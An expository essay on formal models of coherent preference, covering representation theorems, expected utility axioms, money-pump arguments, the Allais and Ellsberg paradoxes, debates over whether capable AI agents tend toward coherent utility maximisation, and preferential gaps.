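# Formal models of coherent preferences and what a complete definition of value coherence would need

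## Preferences, utility functions and the parts of a definition of coherence

A formal model of preference describes how an agent compares options, such as tea and coffee, two jobs, or two possible futures for a city. An agent, in this literature, is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. Decision theorists, economists and logicians have worked out exact conditions under which such comparisons count as coherent. These conditions concern how the comparisons fit together, and rarely what is being compared. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. Under the theory, this preference is irrational only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

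Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, and took a preference for X over Y to mean that X gave more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early 1900s that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately, and that social scientists should settle for rankings. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a number derived from it.

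It is harder to say whether the resulting theory can define coherence for human values, because people's values are incomplete, they conflict and change, and they cannot simply be inferred from behaviour.

### The preference relation

Formal models of preference start from one relation between options, written A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as preferred as B. Three further notions follow from it.

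- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ~ B: both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.
- A preferential gap: neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds.

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) suggest thinking of a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire with one question for every pair of options. The answers give her ranking of the options but not how strongly she prefers one to another.

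In both indifference and a preferential gap, a person has no strict preference between two options. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the conditions on rational preference, distinguishes them by whether a small change to one option would produce a preference. Without some such test, the distinction would have no practical content. Suppose someone cannot choose between an apple and an orange, and a friend adds a penny to the apple. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer the apple with the penny, but if she had a preferential gap, she may still have no preference. The study partly stipulates this, counting a case as indifference if any worsening of either option, however slight, would produce a preference.

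The discussion below relies mainly on two conditions on the relation. *Completeness* requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both, which rules out preferential gaps. *Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

### From an ordering to numbers

Suppose Ines's canteen serves curry, soup, salad and a sandwich. She prefers the curry to everything else, is indifferent between soup and salad, and prefers either of those to the sandwich. She can compare all six pairs, and her answers are consistent, so she could write the dishes on lined paper, with better dishes on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses this picture to explain completeness and transitivity. Completeness gives every option a line, and transitivity ensures that no option needs two lines. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher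 numbers is an ordinal utility function.

One way to find such numbers is to count how many dishes, including itself, each dish is at least as preferred as. The column headed *u* holds these counts, and *v* is another assignment that works equally well.

| Dish | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 4 | 100 |
| Soup | 3 | 2 |
| Salad | 3 | 2 |
| Sandwich | 1 | −7 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general result for finite sets. Let S be a finite set of options and ≽ a preference relation on it. Then ≽ is complete and transitive if and only if there is a function *u* such that, for all A and B in S, *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

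Counting proves one direction. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as preferred as every option that B is at least as preferred as, so A's count is no smaller than B's. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≽ A, so B's count includes everything in A's count. It also includes B itself, which A's count leaves out, so B's count is strictly larger. For the other direction, "at least as large as" is complete and transitive on numbers, so a relation that matches the order of numbers assigned to the options must be complete and transitive too.

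MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* extends the equivalence to countable sets. For larger infinite sets, Gérard Debreu's theorem adds the condition that preferences are continuous. This means that for each option, the set of options ranked equal to or above it and the set ranked equal to or below it must each include its boundary.

Only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The 98-point gap between curry and soup in the *v* column does not mean that Ines likes curry much more than soup, because *u* describes the same preferences with a gap of one point. Averages of these numbers are also meaningless, so theories of choice under risk build a richer scale using lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

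A utility function cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference has a sensible reason behind it, and they conflict only when all three are combined. A utility function for them would need *u*(one) > *u*(two) > *u*(three) > *u*(one), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself.

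A preferential gap also makes it impossible to represent the person's preferences with numbers, but for a different reason. Whatever numbers the apple and the orange receive, either one is larger or they are equal, so the numbers would represent a preference or an indifference that the person does not have.

### What a representation theorem establishes

The result about finite sets is the simplest representation theorem. A representation theorem proves that preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if a certain mathematical object can describe them. The object need not be a single number for each option.

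Suppose a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee has a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last, so her indifference is not transitive and no ordinal utility function fits her preferences. A looser representation may still fit, in which each cup gets an *interval* of numbers and A ≻ B means that all of A's interval lies above all of B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fishburn with the result that such a representation exists if and only if the preferences are complete and meet a condition weaker than transitivity: whenever A ≻ B and C ≻ D, either A ≻ D or C ≻ B.

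A theorem of this kind does not show that the utility function exists inside the agent and drives her choices. Ines's preferences fit *u*, *v* and infinitely many other functions equally well, and the ranking gives no reason to think that any one of them is in her head. The curry's higher utility records her preference for it and is not her reason for choosing it. Some people do write numbers down when they decide, such as a tenant who scores flats in a spreadsheet, but it takes separate evidence to show that someone decides this way.

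Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the same objection to richer theorems, which derive from an agent's preferences both a probability function, meant to represent her beliefs, and a utility function, meant to represent her desires. They observe that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a machine. In their more elaborate example, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg treat as dispositions to behave, stay the same. The theorem therefore still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

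The theorem assumes nothing about how belief, desire and preference are related. As they point out, the objection that no mind could be mismatched with its own behaviour in this way needs such an assumption, though the objection may be correct. The argument seems right to me whether or not Holmes's injury is possible, because a proof about the pattern of preferences has no premise about what produces the pattern.

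Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a more extreme case, in which a man has a clear idea of what would make him happy but a fault in his "operating system" leads him to choose the option that makes him least happy every time. His choices are consistent, because they maximise a preference relation, but that relation is the exact reverse of the one he has in mind.

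### Preferences and values

A preference compares two options. A person's values are what she cares about and would cite as reasons, such as the welfare of animals, thrift, or loyalty to a friend. People with different values can easily have the same preferences. Suppose Ines and Tomas both rank the canteen's curry first, its soup and salad equal second, and its sandwich last. Ines does so because the curry is vegan, the soup and salad contain cheese, and the sandwich contains ham. Tomas does so because the curry is cheapest, the soup and salad cost the same, and the sandwich costs most. The same utility function describes both of them. If the canteen then adds a beef stew at half the price of the curry, Tomas ranks it first and Ines ranks it last.

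People who share a value can also have different preferences. Two people who care equally about their health may rank butter and margarine in opposite orders because they have read different advice.

Logicians have tried to define some value terms, such as "good", using only comparisons. Brogan proposed in 1919 that a state of affairs is good if it is better than its negation. In 1966, Chisholm and Sosa proposed that it is good if it is better than some state of affairs that is neither better nor worse than its own negation. Definitions like these can imply that a vegan lunch is good in Ines's eyes, but they don't explain why she thinks so. A ranking can therefore meet every ordering condition even though the reasons behind it conflict. A person with a few clear and compatible values may also have preferential gaps where those values don't apply.

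### Five questions for a definition of value coherence

A complete definition must first specify *what objects the preferences compare*. Economists usually use bundles of goods, and most philosophers use propositions about how the world might be. The choice matters because few people have a fixed preference between a coffee and a beer; it depends on the hour, the weather and the meal. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent". Everyday statements of preference leave out much of this. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat, or, if she already has a cat, that she would like a dog as well.

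A definition also needs an account of ownership, meaning what fact makes a preference a given person's. Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. Their mentalist opponents hold that preferences are states of mind, which help to cause choices and can also concern things nobody gets to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Functionalists identify preferences by the role they play in the best explanation of behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant illustrate the problem with a manager who receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer infers that she prefers A to B, but she never read the files and likes whatever is on top.

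*Which consistency conditions apply* depends in part on the answer about ownership. If preferences are just choices, completeness is almost guaranteed, since a person who must choose will choose something, but if they are judgements, she may have made none. Many philosophers therefore reject completeness as a requirement of rationality, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists still require that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions. Larry Temkin argues against transitivity on the grounds that different features may rightly matter in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars, safety between another and beauty between a third. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", and that how desirable a fully described car is should not depend on which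 car it is compared with.

Axioms of this sort are either satisfied or violated. One cycle among ten thousand comparisons violates transitivity, as does complete disorder, so a definition meant for real people also needs to say how to measure conflicts and how to repair them. Rankings that are each transitive can also combine into an overall preference that is not. A client might compare three designs for a house, ranking them A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on looks, and C, A, B on fire safety. If she prefers whichever design ranks higher on more of these aspects, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She could instead convert everything into money, treat every conflict as a tie, weigh the aspects by feel, or revise one of the three rankings. Each method has drawbacks, and Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining such rankings meets four plausible-looking conditions and also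 gives a complete and transitive result. Robert Nozick doubted that there is always a correct weighting to find, because he thought a person partly assigns weights to her reasons in the act of deciding.

The last part of a definition is *how to treat change and reflection*. Habit, imitation and religious conversion all alter what people prefer. Someone's preferences at twenty and at fifty may each be complete and transitive, yet differ on nearly everything. The axioms apply to one moment at a time, so they don't settle whether this is incoherence or ordinary growth. Preferences can also change on reflection. Richard Arneson defined a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from her current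 preferences. It may be harder still if, as Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in 1993, people often construct their preferences at the moment someone asks.

The main views of coherence address different questions from this set. Expected utility theory is the most exact about consistency conditions, but it takes the options and the agent as given. Work on recorded choices attributes preferences to a person based on what she does, and can measure how far she departs from consistency. Philosophers who look for coherence among reasons and principles, and researchers who try to build one utility function out of conflicting preferences, say the most about how to repair incoherence. Theories of idealised reflection focus on what a person would come to want.

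## Coherence as maximising one expected utility function

Ines prefers curry to soup and soup to a sandwich for lunch. This ranking doesn't determine whether she should choose the soup or a coin toss between curry and the sandwich. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. On the corresponding view of coherence, a person's preferences are coherent if and only if a single utility function, used in this way, ranks all gambles as the person does.

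The case for this view combines a theorem with an argument about losses. By the theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy four modest-looking conditions ranks gambles by expected utility. The argument is that someone who violates these conditions can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

### From four axioms to one utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The theory concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. The notation pA + (1−p)B means the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. A two-stage lottery is treated as identical to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Two of the theory's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two concern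 how lotteries combine.

- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every lottery C and every p above 0.

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence means that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two lotteries never changes which one a person prefers.

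Independence is plausible because a lottery gives only one of its prizes. A diner's preference between soup and salad may depend on whether bread comes with them, since bread eaten with soup can improve it. But if a coin toss gives Ines a salad on tails, she never has that salad with what she gets on heads, so it should not affect whether she prefers soup or a sandwich on heads. Even so, *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) counts independence among the most controversial axioms in decision theory.

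The proof of the theorem compares every outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates this with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and Rome to a remote village. Let the *p-lottery* be the lottery that gives Paris with probability p and the village otherwise.

1. *A higher chance of Paris is always better.* Compare the 0.8-lottery with the 0.5-lottery. Both give Paris on 50% of draws and the village on 20%. On the remaining 30%, one gives Paris and the other gives the village, so by independence the traveller prefers the 0.8-lottery.
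2. *Exactly one p-lottery is as good as Rome.* The p-lotteries that beat Rome all have higher chances of Paris than those that lose to it. By continuity, there is no lowest chance that beats Rome and no highest chance that loses to it, so some chance lies between the two groups. By completeness, the traveller is indifferent between Rome and the lottery with that chance. Suppose the chance is 0.7. Then Rome's utility is 0.7, Paris's is 1 and the village's is 0.
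3. *Every lottery is as good as some p-lottery.* The axioms together imply that replacing a prize with something she likes equally well makes a lottery no better or worse. So she can replace Rome, wherever it appears, with the 0.7-lottery.

Suppose a travel agent offers her a choice between two lotteries. Lottery Y gives Paris with probability 0.2, Rome with probability 0.6 and the village with probability 0.2. Lottery Z gives Paris with probability 0.65 and the village otherwise. Replacing Rome in Y with the 0.7-lottery raises the chance of Paris to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 and leaves a 0.38 chance of the village. Since 0.65 is more than 0.62, she prefers Z. Y's expected utility is also 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62. In general, if L(x) is the probability that lottery L gives outcome x, its expected utility is the sum of L(x) × u(x) over all outcomes, and A ≽ B exactly when A's expected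 utility is at least as large as B's.

The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies completeness and transitivity, because real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. She also satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third, C, multiplies both expected utilities by the same positive p and adds the same amount, (1−p) × u(C), to each, which doesn't change their order.

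The choice of 1 for Paris and 0 for the village was arbitrary. Any function *v* = a*u* + b, with a above 0, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive affine transformation, and it resembles the relation between Celsius and Fahrenheit. With a = 4 and b = 1, Paris gets 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1. Lottery Y then scores 3.48 and Z scores 3.6, so Z still ranks higher. Squaring the original numbers would keep the order of the three destinations but lower Rome to 0.49. The 0.6-lottery would then rank above Rome, although the traveller prefers Rome.

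The numbers now represent more than the order of her preferences. On every scale that fits those preferences, the gap in utility between the village and Rome is 70% of the gap between the village and Paris. She might put Rome at 0.7 because she likes it nearly as much as Paris, or because she likes it only moderately and hates taking risks, so the theorem does not support reading the numbers as a measure of how much she would enjoy each holiday.

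Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, to show that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient. Li (2025) proved the theorem in a similar program, Lean 4. Such programs check that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but a person still has to choose the right axioms. Li's printed version of continuity allows B to be tied with A, yet still requires some mixture of A and C to be strictly better than B. Independence makes that impossible, because mixing A with something worse never improves it, so only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms as printed. Requiring A ≻ B ≻ C, as in the list above, removes the problem.

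### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like casino bets, but most decisions do not. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* traces the standard theory of choice, subjective expected utility, to this work, which drew on earlier ideas of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

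Savage distinguished *states*, the ways the world might be, from *outcomes*, what the person ends up with. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
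| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The cook's preferences between bets reveal what she believes about the egg. If she would rather win $100 if the egg is good than if it is rotten, and the same holds for any other prize, then she thinks it is more likely to be good. She can put a number on this belief by comparing bets on the egg with bets on coin tosses. Suppose she considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally likely. If she would rather bet on the egg being good than on any 900 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 950 of them than on the egg being good, her probability that it is good lies between 0.88 and 0.93. More tosses divide the possibilities more finely, which narrows the range.

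Savage proved that if preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function *u* unique up to positive affine transformation, that together represent them. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over states, of P(state) times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. The *sure-thing principle* serves as the independence axiom. It requires that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, a person's preference between them should depend only on their outcomes in the other states.

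This result requires a person to have preferences over every possible act, where an act is any function from states to outcomes. This includes an act that gives the cook a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Outcomes must also have the same value in every state, which is hard to maintain for an umbrella, whose value depends on the weather. A person deciding what to do may also have beliefs about which act she will choose. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that theorems in Savage's framework have trouble accommodating those beliefs.

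Richard Jeffrey removed the division between states, acts and outcomes, and Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem. In their theory, a person has preferences between propositions, such as "the egg is good" and "I break it into the bowl", and prefers the one she would rather learn is true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that the proposition is true. The theory doesn't require anyone to rank impossible acts, and it can describe what a person hopes for as well as what she can do.

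The drawback is that preferences no longer fix a single probability function. Suppose the cook thinks a good egg and a rotten egg equally likely, and assigns them desirabilities of 1 and −1. She might instead think a good egg three times as likely as a rotten one, and assign them ⅔ and −2. In both cases the average is 0, so she prefers a good egg to no news and no news to a rotten egg. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory allows probabilities and desirabilities to be adjusted together in this way across all her propositions at once, without changing her preferences. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions that ordered all the propositions in such a theory in the same way would be the same function. Her preferences can therefore leave open even which of two propositions she finds more likely. This is a real loss for a definition of value coherence,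 because an observer who knows all her preferences may still be unable to separate what she wants from what she believes.

### Losing by one's own preferences

None of these theorems shows that violating an axiom leads to a loss. They show only that no expected utility function represents the preferences of someone who violates independence, not that she has contradicted herself as someone who believes both P and not-P has. Piper observes in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that decision theorists have never settled on a formal meaning for "consistency" in rational choice. If violating the axioms is a mistake, a separate argument has to show why, usually the money pump argument.

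Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who is negotiating a job in 1955 and has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige is worth the slightly lower pay. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap back to the full one. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

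If she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, she can protect herself by reasoning backwards from the last one. Once she held the associate contract, she would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second swap would leave her with her original contract and $60 less. She prefers to stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for the assistant professorship, which she wanted more than her original contract.

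The dean can get around her foresight by changing the order of his offers. He first asks for $20 to let her keep the full professorship and make no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate contract at no charge, and if she refuses that, for the assistant contract, also at no charge. She knows she would accept the assistant contract if he offered it, so at the associate offer she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would choose associate. Refusing to pay now will therefore make her an associate professor. She prefers being a full professor with $20 less, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the full professorship for free.

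In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) designed a scheme like this to meet an objection to earlier ones. This kind of reasoning, called backward induction in game theory, normally requires a person to trust that she will choose rationally later even if she has already chosen irrationally, which is a strange thing to trust. In the dean's new scheme, backward induction leads her to pay at once, after which there are no more choices, so the argument requires her to trust only a self who has made no mistakes. If adding the same sum to every contract would leave her preferences unchanged, a longer scheme can take more than $1,000,000 from her.

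Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference, but Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump applies only to these cycles. For example, if the coffee drinker with the sweet tooth cared only about taste, she would be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but still prefer three to one. Gustafsson builds gambles out of the options, such as rolling a die to decide how many lumps she gets.

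| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| H | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| K | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

G is at least as good as H on every roll, and better on 5 or 6, when it gives three lumps and H gives one. For similar reasons, H beats K and K beats G. She now has a cycle of strict preferences, and the dean's scheme works on her too.

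The pump for independence needs no such construction. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose Sam has these preferences and holds a ticket that lets him toss a coin for $3 million if a die shows 1 to 4, and gives him nothing otherwise. The ticket gives him a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall.

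An exploiter now asks Sam for $100 to go away. If Sam refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, the exploiter will offer him $1 million in place of the coin toss. Sam knows he would accept, so refusing to pay would leave him with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He would rather keep his original ticket, even for $100, so he pays. If he had refused both offers, he would have kept the same ticket and been $100 better off however the die and the coin landed.

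*Money-Pump Arguments* does not offer a full money pump for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two sweets to one and one sweet to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second sweet. This person would pay the same fixed price to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to remove a one-in-a-million risk. An exploiter can therefore collect a fixed fee for removing a tiny risk, but the buyer still gets something she wanted, and Gustafsson concedes that this is only close to exploitation. The book also has a pump against preferential gaps, which needs an extra principle of precaution and which the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects.

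### What the pumps assume

Gustafsson makes his assumptions explicit, and some of them are easy to grant. One is that a person who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up something, perhaps very little, to get the thing she prefers. Another is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He also assumes that rationality does not depend on luck, so preferences that would force someone into an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. The rarity of exploiters like the dean is therefore no objection to his argument.

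A person can miss a sure gain without being exploitable. Suppose someone makes an endless series of offers, each adding to the money on the table, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. A perfectly sensible person could have had more by stopping later, wherever she stops. Gustafsson therefore does not count missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality. The fault that money pumps reveal has to be the narrower one of paying for something that was already free.

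Most of the dispute concerns an assumption he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, and not on options that have already gone. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this in 1990. In his theory of resolute choice, a person adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when she would otherwise prefer to do something else. Sam could plan to refuse both offers and then turn down the $1 million when it came. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves, and expresses doubt that people are psychologically capable of it.

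Gustafsson argues that resolute choice fails on every interpretation. If Sam turns down the million while preferring to take it, he acts against a preference that already reflects everything he cares about. If adopting the plan makes him stop wanting the million, he escapes the money pump by giving up the preferences it was meant to show to be irrational. If he instead comes to care about keeping to plans for its own sake, Gustafsson thinks he is irrational, because his reason for adopting the plan no longer applies once the die has landed, and he is left caring only that he once decided on it.

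Critics who focus on artificial agents are less convinced by separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that it makes agents ignore their own past choices. The blog essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* argues that separability does not hold for "updateless" agents, which choose the best overall policy in advance and then carry it out whatever they learn. For such an agent, turning down the million is part of the policy it judged best, so it has no reason to deviate even if its preference at the moment differs from that policy.

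This disagreement weakens the argument for independence more than the argument against cycles. Separability implies that branches of the decision tree that can no longer occur are irrelevant to a choice. Independence implies that what a person gets on tails is irrelevant to what she should prefer on heads. These ideas are very similar, so someone who rejects independence because she thinks the branches interact has much the same reason to reject separability. Rejecting separability is less help to the academic with the three contracts, because she prefers another contract to whichever one she resolves to keep. She therefore cannot identify a best plan to be resolute about.

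### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to independence. It can be stated using a draw from a hundred numbered tickets and four lotteries that pay as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
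| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 guarantees a fortune, and L4 to L3, because L4 offers a much larger prize with almost the same chance of winning (10% instead of 11%). No utility function fits both preferences. If L1 has a higher expected utility than L2, then 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). If L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then it is smaller.

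The table was Savage's reply. He admitted he had at first shared the common preferences, but noticed that L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do L3 and L4. On tickets 1 to 11, L3 is identical to L1 and L4 to L2. He decided he had made an error and reversed his preference between L3 and L4. A person could also restore consistency by switching from L1 to L2. *On rereading Savage* (2021) suggests that this may be the more consistent choice, but points out that it means giving up the risk aversion that made L1 attractive.

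People who stand by the common preferences are choosing systematically, and prospect theory, a psychological model of choice, can represent their preferences. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p). If u($0) = 0, preferring L1 requires u($1 million) × (1 − π(0.89)) > π(0.10) × u($5 million), and preferring L4 requires π(0.10) × u($5 million) > π(0.11) × u($1 million). Some utilities satisfy both inequalities as long as π(0.10) > 0 and π(0.89) + π(0.11) < 1, which prospect theory permits. Since a numerical model fits these preferences too, the existence of a model cannot be what makes preferences rational.

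*Money-Pump Arguments* replies with another pump. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Sam holds L3 (heads) or L2 (tails). After the toss, an exploiter will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $10. Sam has the common preferences, so he knows he will pay however the coin lands. Before the toss, however, he can see that the exchanges would not change his overall odds, which are a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. He would therefore pay $5 now to prevent the offers, which leaves him $5 poorer than if he had refused everything.

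This argument is better than simply insisting on independence, because even cautious people would rather not end up with the same chances of the same prizes and less money. But it still assumes separability. Sam could avoid the loss by deciding before the toss to refuse the exchanges, which raises the earlier dispute about plans again. Other defenders of the common preferences deny that the outcomes are the same, since winning nothing may be worse after passing up a certain million than when there was never much chance of winning.

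Daniel Ellsberg found a similar problem for Savage's derivation of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. No single probability function represents both preferences, although both are easy to understand as a preference for bets with known odds. The argument about coins and separability also applies to these preferences.

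### The claim that capable agents become coherent

Some writers on artificial intelligence have used money pump arguments to predict how capable AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would try to give themselves preferences that fit a utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources that could serve their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people should expect highly capable agents to look like expected utility maximisers, because any departure that people could detect would be a loss the agent could have avoided.

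Gustafsson's argument is not enough to predict whether real agents will change their preferences. His conclusion is about what is rational, so he can ignore how rarely exploiters appear. A prediction depends on how often agents' preferences cause them losses and whether they can do anything about it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions under which an agent would change without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may involve a logical relation among all its preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to matter. The agent must also be able to alter its preferences, and the loss must make it want to. This last condition might not hold, because someone who pays to go round a cycle approves of every exchange along the way and could conclude that losing the money was worth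 it.

Katja Grace, who wrote that page, makes a weaker claim than Omohundro or Yudkowsky. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is a pressure towards coherence, but nobody knows how strong it is. This pressure could act through agents reforming themselves, designers or selection processes favouring coherent agents, or coherent agents outcompeting others.

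Grace is replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. She answers that coherence also depends on what is going on inside the agent. She imagines a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what is in effect the original membership. The assistant has a reason to change if it in fact wants its user to have money and a good membership but weighs these differently from one decision to the next, even though an observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence first.

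Humans are evidence that the pressure towards coherence can be weak. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices and have not become coherent over hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that this is an uncertain guide to AI, because well-designed computers have sometimes quickly achieved things that took humans that long.

Even strong pressure towards coherence wouldn't determine which coherent preferences an agent ends up with. Grace guesses that the agent would usually settle on preferences close to the ones it started with. For example, an agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. Cyclic preferences have no such middle value. The academic in the dean's office can become consistent by reversing any one of her three preferences, and her favourite contract will then be the full, associate or assistant professorship, depending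 on which she reverses. The axioms and the money pumps count equally against all three preferences, so they don't help her decide which to reverse.

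## Coherence without complete preferences

A person has a preferential gap when they neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Expected utility theory treats every such gap as a fault because it violates completeness. A rival view drops completeness but keeps most of the theory's other conditions. Its defenders hold that preferences with gaps can still be coherent.

Completeness had doubters from the start, including von Neumann and Morgenstern. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as Duarte (2026) recalls in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*. Aumann thought none of the axioms describes real people accurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

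### The small-improvement argument

Noor, a violinist, has two offers: a post in an orchestra and a place at medical school. After long thought, she prefers neither. The orchestra then raises the salary by £500. Noor prefers the better-paid post to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to medical school.

Like the penny added to the apple, the raise shows that she was not indifferent between the original offers. If she had liked the original post exactly as much as medicine, then by transitivity she would have preferred the better-paid post to medicine. She had no preference between the better-paid post and medicine, so she had a gap between the original offers.

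Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In 1986, Joseph Raz treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Ruth Chang later used it to argue that two options can be "on a par", which she counts as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The relation ≽ has no separate way to represent parity, so formal models leave such options unranked.

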